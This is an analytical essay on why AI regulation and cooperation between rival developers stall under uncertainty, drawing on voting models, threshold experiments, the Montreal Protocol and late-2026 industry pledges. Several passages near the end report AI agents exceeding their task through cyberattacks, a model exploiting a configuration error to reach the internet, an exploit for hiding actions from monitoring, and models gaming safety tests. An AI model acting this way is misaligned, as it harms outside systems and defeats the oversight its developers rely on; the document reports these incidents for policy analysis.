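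Support for a reform depends as much on its details as on the forecast. A law that added wage insurance and left the dismissal rules alone would put nobody's current job at risk, so office workers would have the same reason to support it as the junior lawyer and the accountant. A ban on replacing office staff with AI would protect existing jobs from the technology. The same 60 voters could then block a change that would benefit most people, this time by passing a law instead of rejecting one.

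A doctors' association that negotiates fees could come closer to Valderrama's case. If its rules let members vote on whether to use AI to read scans, the specialists who now hold the majority might oppose a system that would help most of them, because they fear losing control of the next fee negotiation.

### Waiting for the other side to pay

People may fail to adopt a reform even when they believe that doing nothing is worse. Alberto Alesina and Allan Drazen's *Why are Stabilizations Delayed?* (1991) examines governments that let high inflation and large deficits continue for years, although nearly everyone agreed that they had to end. It explains the delay as a war of attrition, in which each side endures continuing losses in the hope that the other will give in first. The side that gives in pays the larger share of the taxes needed to end the crisis.

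In the labour-market example, employers and unions might both want wage insurance but disagree about who should pay for it. Suppose the scheme costs 100, and the side that gives in pays 70 while the other pays 30. Each side loses 4 for every year of delay, perhaps through strikes or lost skills. A side saves 40 if the other gives in first, so waiting another year is worthwhile if the chance of that happening during the year is above 10 percent.

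Uncertainty keeps the contest going because neither side knows how much the delay is hurting the other. If they both knew, the side that suffered more could see that it would eventually have to give in, and would do so immediately. The gap between the shares also matters. If the split were 52 to 48, waiting could reduce a side's share by only 4 percentage points, and neither side would have a reason to hold out for a year.

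AI might make such contests longer. The employers may expect automation to weaken the unions, while the unions expect layoffs to turn the public against the employers. If each side thinks waiting will help it, both will wait, even if they fully agree that the present situation is bad. A sudden worsening could end the delay by making it too harmful to continue, but a faster advance in AI could just as easily prolong it by convincing one side that it is about to win.

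### Manufactured doubt and useful alarm

The office workers in the example vote yes if they put the chance of rapid AI progress at 75 percent and no if they put it at 50 percent. Opponents can therefore block the reform by making people less sure that progress will be rapid, even if they can't show that it will stall.

Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe this strategy in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), which follows a small group of American physicists who built their careers during the Cold War and later disputed the evidence on tobacco smoke, acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming. One of them, Frederick Seitz, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences, ran a research programme for the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds and later helped to found an institute that challenged climate science. The group rarely had to win a scientific argument, because it only needed the public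 to believe that scientists still disagreed.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in September 2024, looks for lessons about AI in the same two industries. Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer appeared in the 1950s, and in 1954 an American Cancer Society study found a 52 percent higher death rate among smokers. That year, cigarette makers paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty in the science, while research they funded privately confirmed the danger. "Doubt is our product," one tobacco executive said. The companies also supported organisations that called for further studies.

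The United States did not regulate the tobacco industry until 1966, when it required cigarette packets to say that smoking "may be hazardous". The companies had lobbied for this instead of a stronger warning, such as the skull and crossbones that South Dakota had considered. Many of their customers had died long before a 1998 settlement required the four largest companies to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

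The oil companies also expressed their doubts in public. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute, an industry association, linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps. Researchers at ExxonMobil later modelled global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, but the company told the public that such projections were speculative. In 1980 the institute published a booklet that played down the risks, six months after an engineer had told its task force that climate change could halt world economic growth.

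These examples show what companies can do with private knowledge, but they are a poor guide to how often companies express doubt dishonestly. Bommasani and colleagues picked industries whose deception courts and historians had already exposed. Industries that asked for more evidence and turned out to be right would have been less memorable cases. Bommasani and colleagues also say they are not attributing the same motives to AI companies, many of which have published safety plans and called for transparency.

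Delay can also happen without anyone manufacturing doubt. The third case, the internet, was designed for a small community of people who trusted one another. Researchers were warning about weak security by the 1970s. In 1988 a student released a program meant to count the connected machines, and within a day it had compromised between 5 and 10 percent of them. The courts convicted him, but governments did not require structural changes, and the same weaknesses remained when the internet became a commercial network.

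Doubt about AI is also more genuine than the doubt tobacco companies promoted about smoking in 1964. Honest experts disagree by more than twenty years about when AGI will arrive, and an opponent of regulation can quote them. It is more useful to ask whether someone who calls for more evidence is helping to produce it. A company that wants proof of danger before it accepts a law, but keeps its own test results secret and refuses outside testers, is prolonging the doubt it complains about. Bommasani and colleagues recommend outside evaluation, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting accidents, which would make it harder for companies to withhold evidence in this way.

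Advocates of reform can use alarm in the same way, raising the office workers' estimate from 50 to 75 percent without better evidence. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three influential texts about AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity and wants an international halt or strict controls. The investor Marc Andreessen presents technology as the answer to every material problem and regulation as an obstacle. The Distributed AI Research Institute focuses on harm to marginalised communities and defends their right to refuse a technology.

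Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that such stories make AI's course seem already settled, which leaves people fewer policies to consider. For example, warnings of extinction favour centralised control and may crowd out ordinary democratic debate. The study examined only one text per group, which is enough to show how such arguments work but not whether any government acted on them. It also doesn't establish whether the warnings are true, and if they are, there is good reason to consider fewer policies.

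It is easier to see campaigners using alarm about jobs. Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act* reported a poll of just over 2,500 working-class voters, 73 percent of whom worried that AI would lead to job losses. Working Families Power, a campaign group, commissioned the poll, and the article noted that the findings could help progressive politicians who want to regulate the industry. The worry may be real, but the share of voters who worry is not evidence of how many people will lose their jobs, though campaigners can easily present it that way.

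### What uncertainty does to public support

In Verasight's *68% of Americans expect AI to cause widespread job losses* (2026), a May poll of 1,000 Americans, 68 percent agreed that AI would cause widespread job losses within ten years, 21 percent were neutral and 11 percent disagreed. On the office workers' arithmetic, this may not lead to support for reform, because the poll asked about the country, and a person can expect widespread losses and still think her own job is safe.

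*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on the subject, a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Some people read a statement about AI and automation that the researchers had written as a politician's, and a control group read nothing. The statement was either optimistic, pessimistic or balanced, and the balanced version described the future as uncertain. People then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign a petition.

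In the control group, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene and 45 percent were willing to sign. The statements changed these figures as follows, in percentage points:

| Statement | Wanting intervention | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced, "uncertain" | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | no significant change |

People who read that the future was uncertain were more likely to want something done but less likely to say they would help. The drop in willingness to sign came mainly from people who had no clear opinion about AI beforehand. If the same happens in real campaigns, uncertainty could increase a reform's support in opinion polls while depriving it of the activists it needs.

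This evidence is limited. The balanced statement also listed good and bad effects of AI and promised policies to deal with both, so its effect may not have come from uncertainty. The effects were small, and when Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no remaining differences in policy views. Only about 3 percent of the original participants signed a petition on the website, and just over half of those chose the balanced one.

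Changing the expected date of the disruption seems to matter even less. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults and told some of them that AI would cause job losses by 2026, by 2030 or by 2060. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that earlier dates generally did not make people more concerned or more willing to support a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Hearing any of the forecasts made people more concerned about unemployment, but did not increase their support for the policies. In UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, Menon concluded that beliefs about these risks "are stubborn". The survey was run in March 2024, when fewer people had seen AI do much of their work, and the same forecasts might be more persuasive now.

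Fernandez and Rodrik's argument depends on people's uncertainty about their own future, and an experiment by Golin and Rauh comes closer to addressing that. They told workers how likely people in their occupation were to lose their jobs to automation. The information changed how much taxation and government support the workers wanted and made them more likely to say they would join a union, but it did not change their plans to retrain or switch occupations. Most of the effect came from workers whose risk was higher than they had thought. This suggests that people adjust their politics when they learn more about their own prospects, although general preferences about taxes are not the same as a vote on a particular reform.

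But people can respond to better information in opposite ways. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave people in the United States and Germany scientific findings about the likely effects of automation. The findings made them less worried, but their policy demands changed in opposite directions depending on what they had believed before. A reassuring government forecast might therefore win some voters over to a reform and lose others.

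People may also support protection without feeling personally threatened. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports an online experiment with 1,041 working-age adults in the United Kingdom. Using generative AI gave participants a more favourable view of the technology and did not make them think their own jobs were at greater risk, yet they became more supportive of progressive social policies. That is hard to explain if voters only compare their own expected gains and losses. Like the participants who chose a principle for an AI assistant, they may also have been thinking about what would be fair to others.

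None of these experiments varied how sure people were of their own fate and then asked them to vote on a specific AI reform, so they do not directly test whether uncertainty blocks reform. They suggest that opinion is less fixed than in the models, and that many people want government action before they know which action would help them. Politicians may be more cautious than the public. Battiston and colleagues found that parties in Europe and the United States gave AI little space in their programmes. They suggest that parties don't know which voters to appeal to when the long-term winners and losers are unclear.

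## Agreements between rivals when the danger point is unknown

Unlike the office workers who block a reform because they expect to lose from it, rival companies or states can fail to agree even when an agreement would leave them all better off, because each would rather leave the sacrifice to the others. Fear of a shared disaster can overcome this temptation, but it works much better when the parties know how much restraint would prevent the disaster.

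### How an unknown threshold undoes an agreement

Suppose ten AI developers can avoid a disaster if together they give up 100 units of profit by delaying risky models. Each gives up 10, and each loses 30 if the total falls short. A developer that withdraws saves 10 but lowers the total to 90, which triggers the disaster and costs it 30, so nobody withdraws. The economist Scott Barrett used a similar model in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*. Barrett argues that when countries know the threshold and the disaster is bad enough, the threat of it keeps them in the treaty without other enforcement.

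Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be makes no difference here. If the loss could be anything from 15 to 45, with every value equally likely, the average is still 30, and withdrawing still saves only 10.

Now suppose everyone knows that the loss is 30, but the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 150. If all ten developers give up 10 each, they have a 50 percent chance of avoiding the disaster. Each developer's 10 cuts the risk by ten percentage points, which is worth 3 to that developer and 30 to the group. Withdrawing therefore leaves a developer 7 better off, so each withdraws. The total falls to zero, the disaster becomes certain and everyone loses 30, although they could have prevented the disaster by giving up 15 each.

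The agreement can hold even if the developers don't know the threshold exactly. If the threshold lies between 90 and 110, giving up 11 each makes them safe. A developer that withdrew would save 11 but raise the risk by 55 percentage points, an expected loss of 16.5, so it stays. If the range is 80 to 120, they have to give up 12 each. Withdrawing then saves 12 but raises the risk by only 30 points, an expected loss of 9, so the agreement fails. With these numbers, it fails whenever the range is wider than 30 units.

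An agreement can survive a wider range of possible thresholds when the disaster would be worse. If each developer stood to lose 120, contributing 10 would bring it an expected benefit of 12 even if the threshold could be anywhere between 50 and 150, so it would have a selfish reason to contribute. Self-interest might therefore be enough when the danger is that AI could kill everyone, but only if the developers believe this. A developer that expects to lose only 5 will withdraw even if everybody knows exactly where the threshold is.

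### Forty groups of ten

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested the idea on 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany. The students played in groups of ten, and nobody told them that the game was about the climate. Each could buy up to 20 poker chips for the group, the first ten at €0.10 each and the other ten at €1 each. Every chip paid each member €0.05, whoever had bought it.

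In the simplest version, everyone lost €15 unless the group bought at least 150 chips. Split equally, that was 15 chips per player, which cost each of them €6. Before buying, the players proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding. In other versions, a spinning wheel set the size of the loss, the number of chips needed, or both after the players had bought their chips.

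| Threshold (chips) | Loss per player | Average group pledge | Average group purchase | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | €10–20 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| 100–200 | €15 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| 100–200 | €10–20 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Only four of the 20 groups that did not know the threshold bought enough chips to have any chance of escaping, and those four still faced a risk of 80 to 93 percent. Two groups that knew the threshold also missed it, and in each of them one player bought far fewer chips than pledged.

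Players who did not know the threshold proposed higher targets and pledged slightly more than the others, but then bought about half as many chips. About four in five of them bought fewer chips than they had pledged, while 98 percent of the players who knew the threshold bought at least as many as they had pledged. Those who did not know it were not simply selfish, since more than a third bought exactly ten chips, the number available at the low price, but they mostly did not buy the expensive chips.

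Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested how uncertain the threshold must be before cooperation fails. They compared five versions of the game in which the threshold averaged 150 chips but its range differed. Their model predicted that cooperation would fail once the range was wider than about 16 chips.

When the threshold lay between 145 and 155, four of ten groups removed the risk completely, and the other six had at least a 30 percent chance of escaping. When it lay between 140 and 160, all ten groups met with disaster. The same happened between 135 and 165. The share of players who kept their pledges fell from 98 percent with a known threshold to 80, 55, 46 and finally 18 percent as the range widened to 100–200. (The results for the known threshold and the widest range match those of 2012, so they probably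 come from the same groups and are not independent confirmation.)

Narrowing the range from 100–200 to 140–160 removed four fifths of the uncertainty, but every group still failed. Better evidence may therefore do little for cooperation between rivals until the uncertainty falls below the dividing line, and nobody knows where that line is for AI.

The experiments are good evidence that the mechanism is real, but not that it determines how governments behave. The players were equally rich and equally exposed, played for small sums, and could not punish anyone who broke a pledge. Governments and companies deal with one another for years and can retaliate.

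*Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* found that cooperation suffered most when players did not even know the probabilities of the different thresholds. AI could therefore be a harder case than a game with known odds, because this deep uncertainty describes its danger point better. Cooperation improved when players showed early on that they were willing to contribute and share the burden fairly.

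People still seem to cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when there is none, according to earlier research cited in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. Warnings about a point of no return in AI may therefore produce some restraint, though less than the warnings call for. *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (2024), however, argues that tipping points are too uncertain and abstract to trigger action or to serve as policy goals.

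### When uncertainty helps a treaty

Some researchers have concluded the opposite, that uncertainty makes treaties easier to form. In a 1989 article on how international regimes form, the political scientist Oran Young argued that negotiators who can't tell how a rule will affect their own country look for arrangements everyone can accept. His argument applies Buchanan and Tullock's veil to states.

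In 1998, the economists Seonglin Na and Hyun Song Shin modeled the idea with three countries that share an environmental problem. The countries are alike until scientists learn which of them the problem will hurt most. All three join an agreement if they negotiate before then, but some may stay out if they negotiate afterward.

In a simplified version, a joint clean-up costs each of three countries 10 and works only if all three take part. One country will gain 24 from it and the other two will gain 6 each, but nobody knows which is which. Each expects to gain 12, more than the cost, so all three sign. Once they know their positions, two of them would lose 4 each by taking part, so they refuse. The third could still get them to take part by paying them a little over 4 each, if it can credibly promise to pay.

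These results are compatible with Barrett and Dannenberg's because the two studies deal with different kinds of uncertainty. Na and Shin model countries that don't know which of them will gain, whereas the students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment were unsure how much the group had to do. In a 2007 paper, Charles Kolstad examined uncertainty that affects all countries alike and found that, by itself, it reduces the number of countries willing to join an agreement. Learning more before signing could make that number larger or smaller.

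AI involves both kinds of uncertainty. The commentator Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, now dominate the most advanced AI and that the others will struggle to catch up. If he is right, it is becoming clearer who will win, which makes fair terms harder to agree on, while it remains uncertain where the danger begins.

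### What the Montreal Protocol had that AI lacks

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the standard example of a treaty that succeeded despite scientific uncertainty. It limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could damage the ozone layer. In 1985 governments signed a framework convention in Vienna that contained no binding cuts. British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica that year, but researchers were still arguing about its cause when governments met in Montreal.

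The protocol at first required industrial countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and it gave developing countries ten more years. As the evidence grew stronger, governments agreed in 1990 to end the use of these CFCs by 2000 and set up a fund to help poorer countries comply. In 1992 they brought the deadline for industrial countries forward to 1996. The treaty provided for regular scientific reviews, and a large majority of members could deepen the cuts on chemicals it already covered without another round of ratification.

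The negotiators in Montreal knew of no safe threshold, and their agreement did not depend on one. They reached the target of one half by bargaining. Barrett and Dannenberg attribute the treaty's enforcement to its restrictions on trade with countries that stayed outside. A country that would lose more from these restrictions than it would gain by leaving the work to others will want to join, provided it expects the others to join too.

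A similar penalty would keep the ten developers in their agreement. Suppose they agree to give up 15 each, enough to rule out the disaster even if the threshold is 150. A developer that withdraws saves 15 but suffers an expected loss of 4.5, because the risk rises by 15 percentage points. It therefore gains 10.5 on balance, and any larger penalty removes its reason to leave.

AI lacks several conditions that made this possible for CFCs. Chemical companies could develop substitutes, so people could keep using refrigerators without the companies losing customers. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. A company that delays a more capable AI model can't sell an equally capable one that is known to be safe in its place.

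Governments could also check compliance by counting what a limited number of factories produced, and scientists could measure the chemicals in the air. Large data centres are visible, but an outsider can't easily tell what a company is training in them or how much a better algorithm has improved the result. Disputes over inspection helped defeat the plan for international control of atomic energy after the Second World War.

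The United States already restricts trade in AI by limiting exports of advanced chips to China. But the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions gave countries a reason to join because joining exempted them. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei supports chip restrictions so that a slowdown does not let China overtake the United States and its allies. Restrictions meant to keep China behind give it no reason to join an agreement unless Washington offers to lift them in return.

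Finally, the ozone layer could begin to recover after years of inadequate cuts, so governments could start with a weak agreement and strengthen it later. They might not get that chance with AI if a system escaped human control while the first agreement was still weak.

### Promises to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could catch up. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and that, in July, a group of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task, including one on the software company Hugging Face. He believed that an extra year or two before models reach "critical levels of capability" could greatly reduce the danger.

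Nobody knows where those critical levels lie or whether two years would be enough. Amodei's proposal is therefore vulnerable to the same problem seen in the experiments with an unknown threshold. If one company delays a model for six months, it bears all the losses from the delay, but most of the reduction in risk benefits other people.

Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access their own employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first. Amodei acknowledged that some coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support. Agreements between rivals to hold back their products are generally suspect under competition law, even if the rivals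 have good reasons.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed about the need to slow down and promised evaluators with the same access. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would prevent some misuse by customers but do little about a system that escapes while its developer is still testing it.

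The two governments that would have to enforce a slowdown rejected it. According to Alberto, President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the technology critic Karpf (2026) agrees that competition makes AI more dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. His objection fits Na and Shin's model. A company that knows it is ahead may welcome a slowdown that preserves its lead, so its support is weak evidence of what its rivals would accept. Altman's support is somewhat better evidence, if Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI.

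### What companies had done by December 2026

Anthropic kept much of its promise about evaluators. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that Anthropic had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks but can demand narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public. Anthropic chose its own evaluators, so the arrangement is less independent than if a public body had appointed them.

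On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, so it may still keep the promise in full.

OpenAI also paused the training of its most capable models in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, once OpenAI had blocked internet access and fixed flaws that its own agents had found. The safety groups METR and Redwood Research had separately discovered an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions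 from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

This pause lasted less than a month and gave OpenAI time to repair its own defences. A company whose agents break into other people's systems risks lawsuits and lost customers, so it has a reason to pause and fix the problem whether or not its competitors pause too. The pause is therefore weak evidence of whether OpenAI would hold back a model mainly for the benefit of others. Anthropic has removed a pledge to pause unilaterally from its policy, as one would expect from the example of the ten developers.

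Admitting evaluators and repairing security flaws are like the cheap chips. They may reduce the danger considerably, and companies can do both without giving up much of their position in the race. A long delay is like the expensive chips because companies would have to give up more, and Amodei's essay had not produced an agreement on one by early December. The comparison is loose because nobody can determine how many chips AI safety requires or how much each measure contributes.

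### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page of voluntary commitments. The companies promise to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor and have their boards review the results. None of these commitments limits how fast a company may improve its models.

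More than two months later, the Accord was still mostly a plan. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the signatories agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and would "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date.

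The voluntary commitments are not legally enforceable. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give them legal force. A law could add the penalty they lack, but enforcing the present commitments would improve audits without slowing the race.

### The dialogue between the United States and China

In late September, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House expected the two sides to meet by November. The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely, although Washington calls the subject "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI. Neither government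 promised to restrict its companies.

Before Trump travelled to China in November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave the talks more specific aims. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that these aims included preventing misunderstandings, sharing methods for testing advanced models and keeping human judgement in control. Afterwards Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Without a text, neither side can easily show what the agreement covers or that the other has broken it.

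An incident channel could still be useful. If a runaway AI system attacked Chinese networks from an American data centre, a quick call might keep Beijing from treating the attack as an act of war. Shared reports of accidents might also narrow the two governments' estimates of where the danger begins. But the governments may also disagree about how large the danger is. VOA quotes Trump as calling the technology "almost completely good", and a leader who expects AI to do little harm will not give up much to prevent that harm.

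Inspections alone would not solve the problem either. When the threshold could lie anywhere between 50 and 150, each of the ten developers did better by withdrawing, even if it knew that the other nine would contribute. Embedded evaluators could show that Anthropic and OpenAI were both keeping an agreement to slow down, but each company would still need a reason to keep it, such as the threat of losing access to chips or customers. The American government could impose that penalty on American companies. For China, the nearest equivalent would be an offer to relax chip restrictions in exchange for verified limits, but Washington would then have to accept a stronger competitor.

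## Acting early, waiting to learn, and rules that can be revised

Learning more about AI before restricting it might help rival developers agree on limits, if it showed them where the danger begins, but people also come to depend on a technology while they learn about it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can easily change its course, but they don't know what its effects will be. By the time they know, they have built companies, habits and laws around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. A city council in 1905 could have kept cars out of the centre without much trouble, but had little idea what traffic would do to the city. By 1965 the council knew, but restricting cars was harder because many voters drove to work.

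In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) suggest that the dilemma may be more apparent with AI than anywhere else. People can hardly foresee the risks of an AI system until companies have deployed it widely, and by then the system is hard to regulate.

Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to help much. He wanted decision-makers to prefer options that let them discover mistakes quickly and correct them easily. This advice applies to laws as well as machines.

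### The value of keeping a decision open

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out part of the problem using the example of wild land that somebody wants to develop. The owner can wait a year and still build, but can't bring the wilderness back after building. A slightly better expected return is therefore not enough to justify building, because building also destroys the chance to decide later with better information. Option value is the gain from keeping a decision open until people know more, and it matters even to people who don't mind risk.

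Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck describe a factory in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) that costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year. A widget sells for $200 this year, and from next year it will sell for either $300 or $100 forever, with equal odds. At 10 percent interest, building now is worth $600 on average. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $773, even though the owner gives up the first year's sales.

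This seems to be a reason to wait with AI laws too, but irreversibility can also be a reason to act early. In his work on environmental policy, Pindyck pointed out that both the spending to reduce pollution and the damage from it can be irreversible. A power company that has bought expensive filters can't get its money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless, which is a reason to wait. But if the pollution stays in the air for centuries, nobody can undo the harm of having waited. Similarly, a licensing law for AI may drive small companies out of business for good, but a developer that has published a dangerous model on the internet can't recall the copies.

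Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that AI will be mild and a 30 percent chance that it will be harmful. Adopting a rule now leads to a loss of 10 if AI is mild, because the rule was unnecessary, and a gain of 40 if AI is harmful. A legislature that waits will learn which is true and can avoid adopting an unnecessary rule, but if AI is harmful, it will gain less than 40 because some of the damage will already have happened.

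| Choice | If AI is mild (70%) | If AI is harmful (30%) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt a permanent rule now | −10 | +40 | +5 |
| Wait, if late action gains 15 | 0 | +15 | +4.5 |
| Wait, if late action gains 20 | 0 | +20 | +6 |
| Adopt a rule now and repeal it if AI is mild | −2 | +40 | +10.6 |

Waiting is better than adopting a permanent rule only if a late rule could still bring a gain of more than about 16.7. But a rule that the legislature can repeal for a total loss of 2 is much better than either.

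The calculation overstates the value of waiting because it assumes that the evidence always arrives in time. If late action would gain 20 but the evidence has only a 60 percent chance of arriving soon enough, waiting is worth 3.6, less than the permanent rule.

Being able to repeal a rule also makes it easier for people to agree on it when they disagree about the probabilities. If late action would gain 20, a permanent rule is better than waiting only if the chance of harmful AI is above a third, while a repealable rule is better than waiting if the chance is above about 9 percent. Someone who puts the chance at 15 percent and someone who puts it at 60 percent would disagree about the permanent rule but could both vote for the repealable one.

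### Three models of regulating a risky technology

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply this reasoning to AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, which examines how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might cause a disaster. In their model, each industry can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may have a hidden flaw. If there is a flaw, it will eventually become apparent, and some of the industries that have switched will be unable to switch back and will suffer lasting damage that grows with the technology's power. Every year without a disaster makes a flaw less likely, whether or not anyone uses the technology.

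If both technologies suit an industry equally well, it should switch when

Qₙ − Qₒ > μλη [Qₒ / (ρ − gₒ) + (δ − 1)Qₙ / (ρ − gₙ)]

The left side is this year's gain, the new technology's output Qₙ minus the old one's output Qₒ. On the right, μ is the chance that the flaw exists, λ is the yearly rate at which an existing flaw becomes apparent, and η is the chance that the industry can't switch back. The bracket contains everything the industry would lose by being stuck, where δ is the damage as a multiple of the new technology's output, gₒ and gₙ are the two growth rates, and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future.

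To illustrate, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20 percent chance that the new technology has a flaw, which would take 20 years on average to appear. Half of the industries that had switched would be stuck with it, and the damage would be between one and five times an industry's output. The old technology grows at 2 percent a year, and people discount the future at 4 percent. The best course reaches full adoption in about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 percent a year, and in almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8 percent.

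Faster growth from a new technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. When the growth rate is almost as high as the discount rate, output a century from now counts for nearly as much as output today, so a few years of delay sacrifice little of the total value. But if an industry is stuck with a harmful technology, the damage also grows for a very long time. This argument for delay holds only if the damage exceeds what the technology produces. If the damage is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

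The 40 and 60 years are not forecasts, because they depend partly on the assumption that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so that early users gain almost nothing in return for the risk. If it started out 50 percent more productive and grew at 2.6 percent, about 12 percent of industries would switch immediately under the same formula. Acemoglu and Lensman warn that there is "a huge amount of uncertainty" about the values. Their stronger result is that companies will adopt too fast if they bear only part of the damage. A tax on each industry equal to the expected harm to everyone else would correct this, but the government would need to know a great deal about every industry to set it. A cruder policy is to ban the technology from the most dangerous uses until it has a longer safety record and allow the others, somewhat as the European Union's AI Act singles out "high-risk"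 uses.

Gans (2024) argues in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that people may discover many of AI's harms only by using it, in which case they would learn nothing about those harms by waiting. He therefore disputes the assumption that society learns just by letting time pass.

In an invented example that fits his model, using AI everywhere brings benefits worth 10 a year, but there is a 30 percent chance that AI is harmful and also does 40 of damage a year. The expected loss in the first year is 2. If a year of use reveals whether AI is harmful and people can then stop, they will continue only if it is harmless, so the second year is worth 7 on average. They should therefore start now, for an expected gain of 5 over the two years. If they can't stop, they expect to lose another 2 in the second year and should never start. If a laboratory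 could reveal the truth within a year without anyone using AI, they should wait, because they would gain 7 on average without the first year's loss.

So the two papers disagree mainly about where the evidence comes from. Some recent evidence supports Gans. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, report that testing models before release has become less reliable because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Laboratory tests may therefore miss dangerous abilities. But learning through use is a dangerous way to find out whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. It is better suited to slow, reversible harms, and Acemoglu and Lensman doubt that even some everyday uses meet those conditions. They write that schools may be unable to remove chatbots once pupils rely on them, even if the chatbots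 turn out to damage learning.

A limited start is sometimes the best compromise. One case in Gans's model has a 20 percent chance of harm, no way to reverse adoption, and a chance of noticing the harm equal to the share of the economy that uses AI. The best first step in this case is to use AI in two thirds of the economy, which leaves a third that people can still protect if AI proves harmful.

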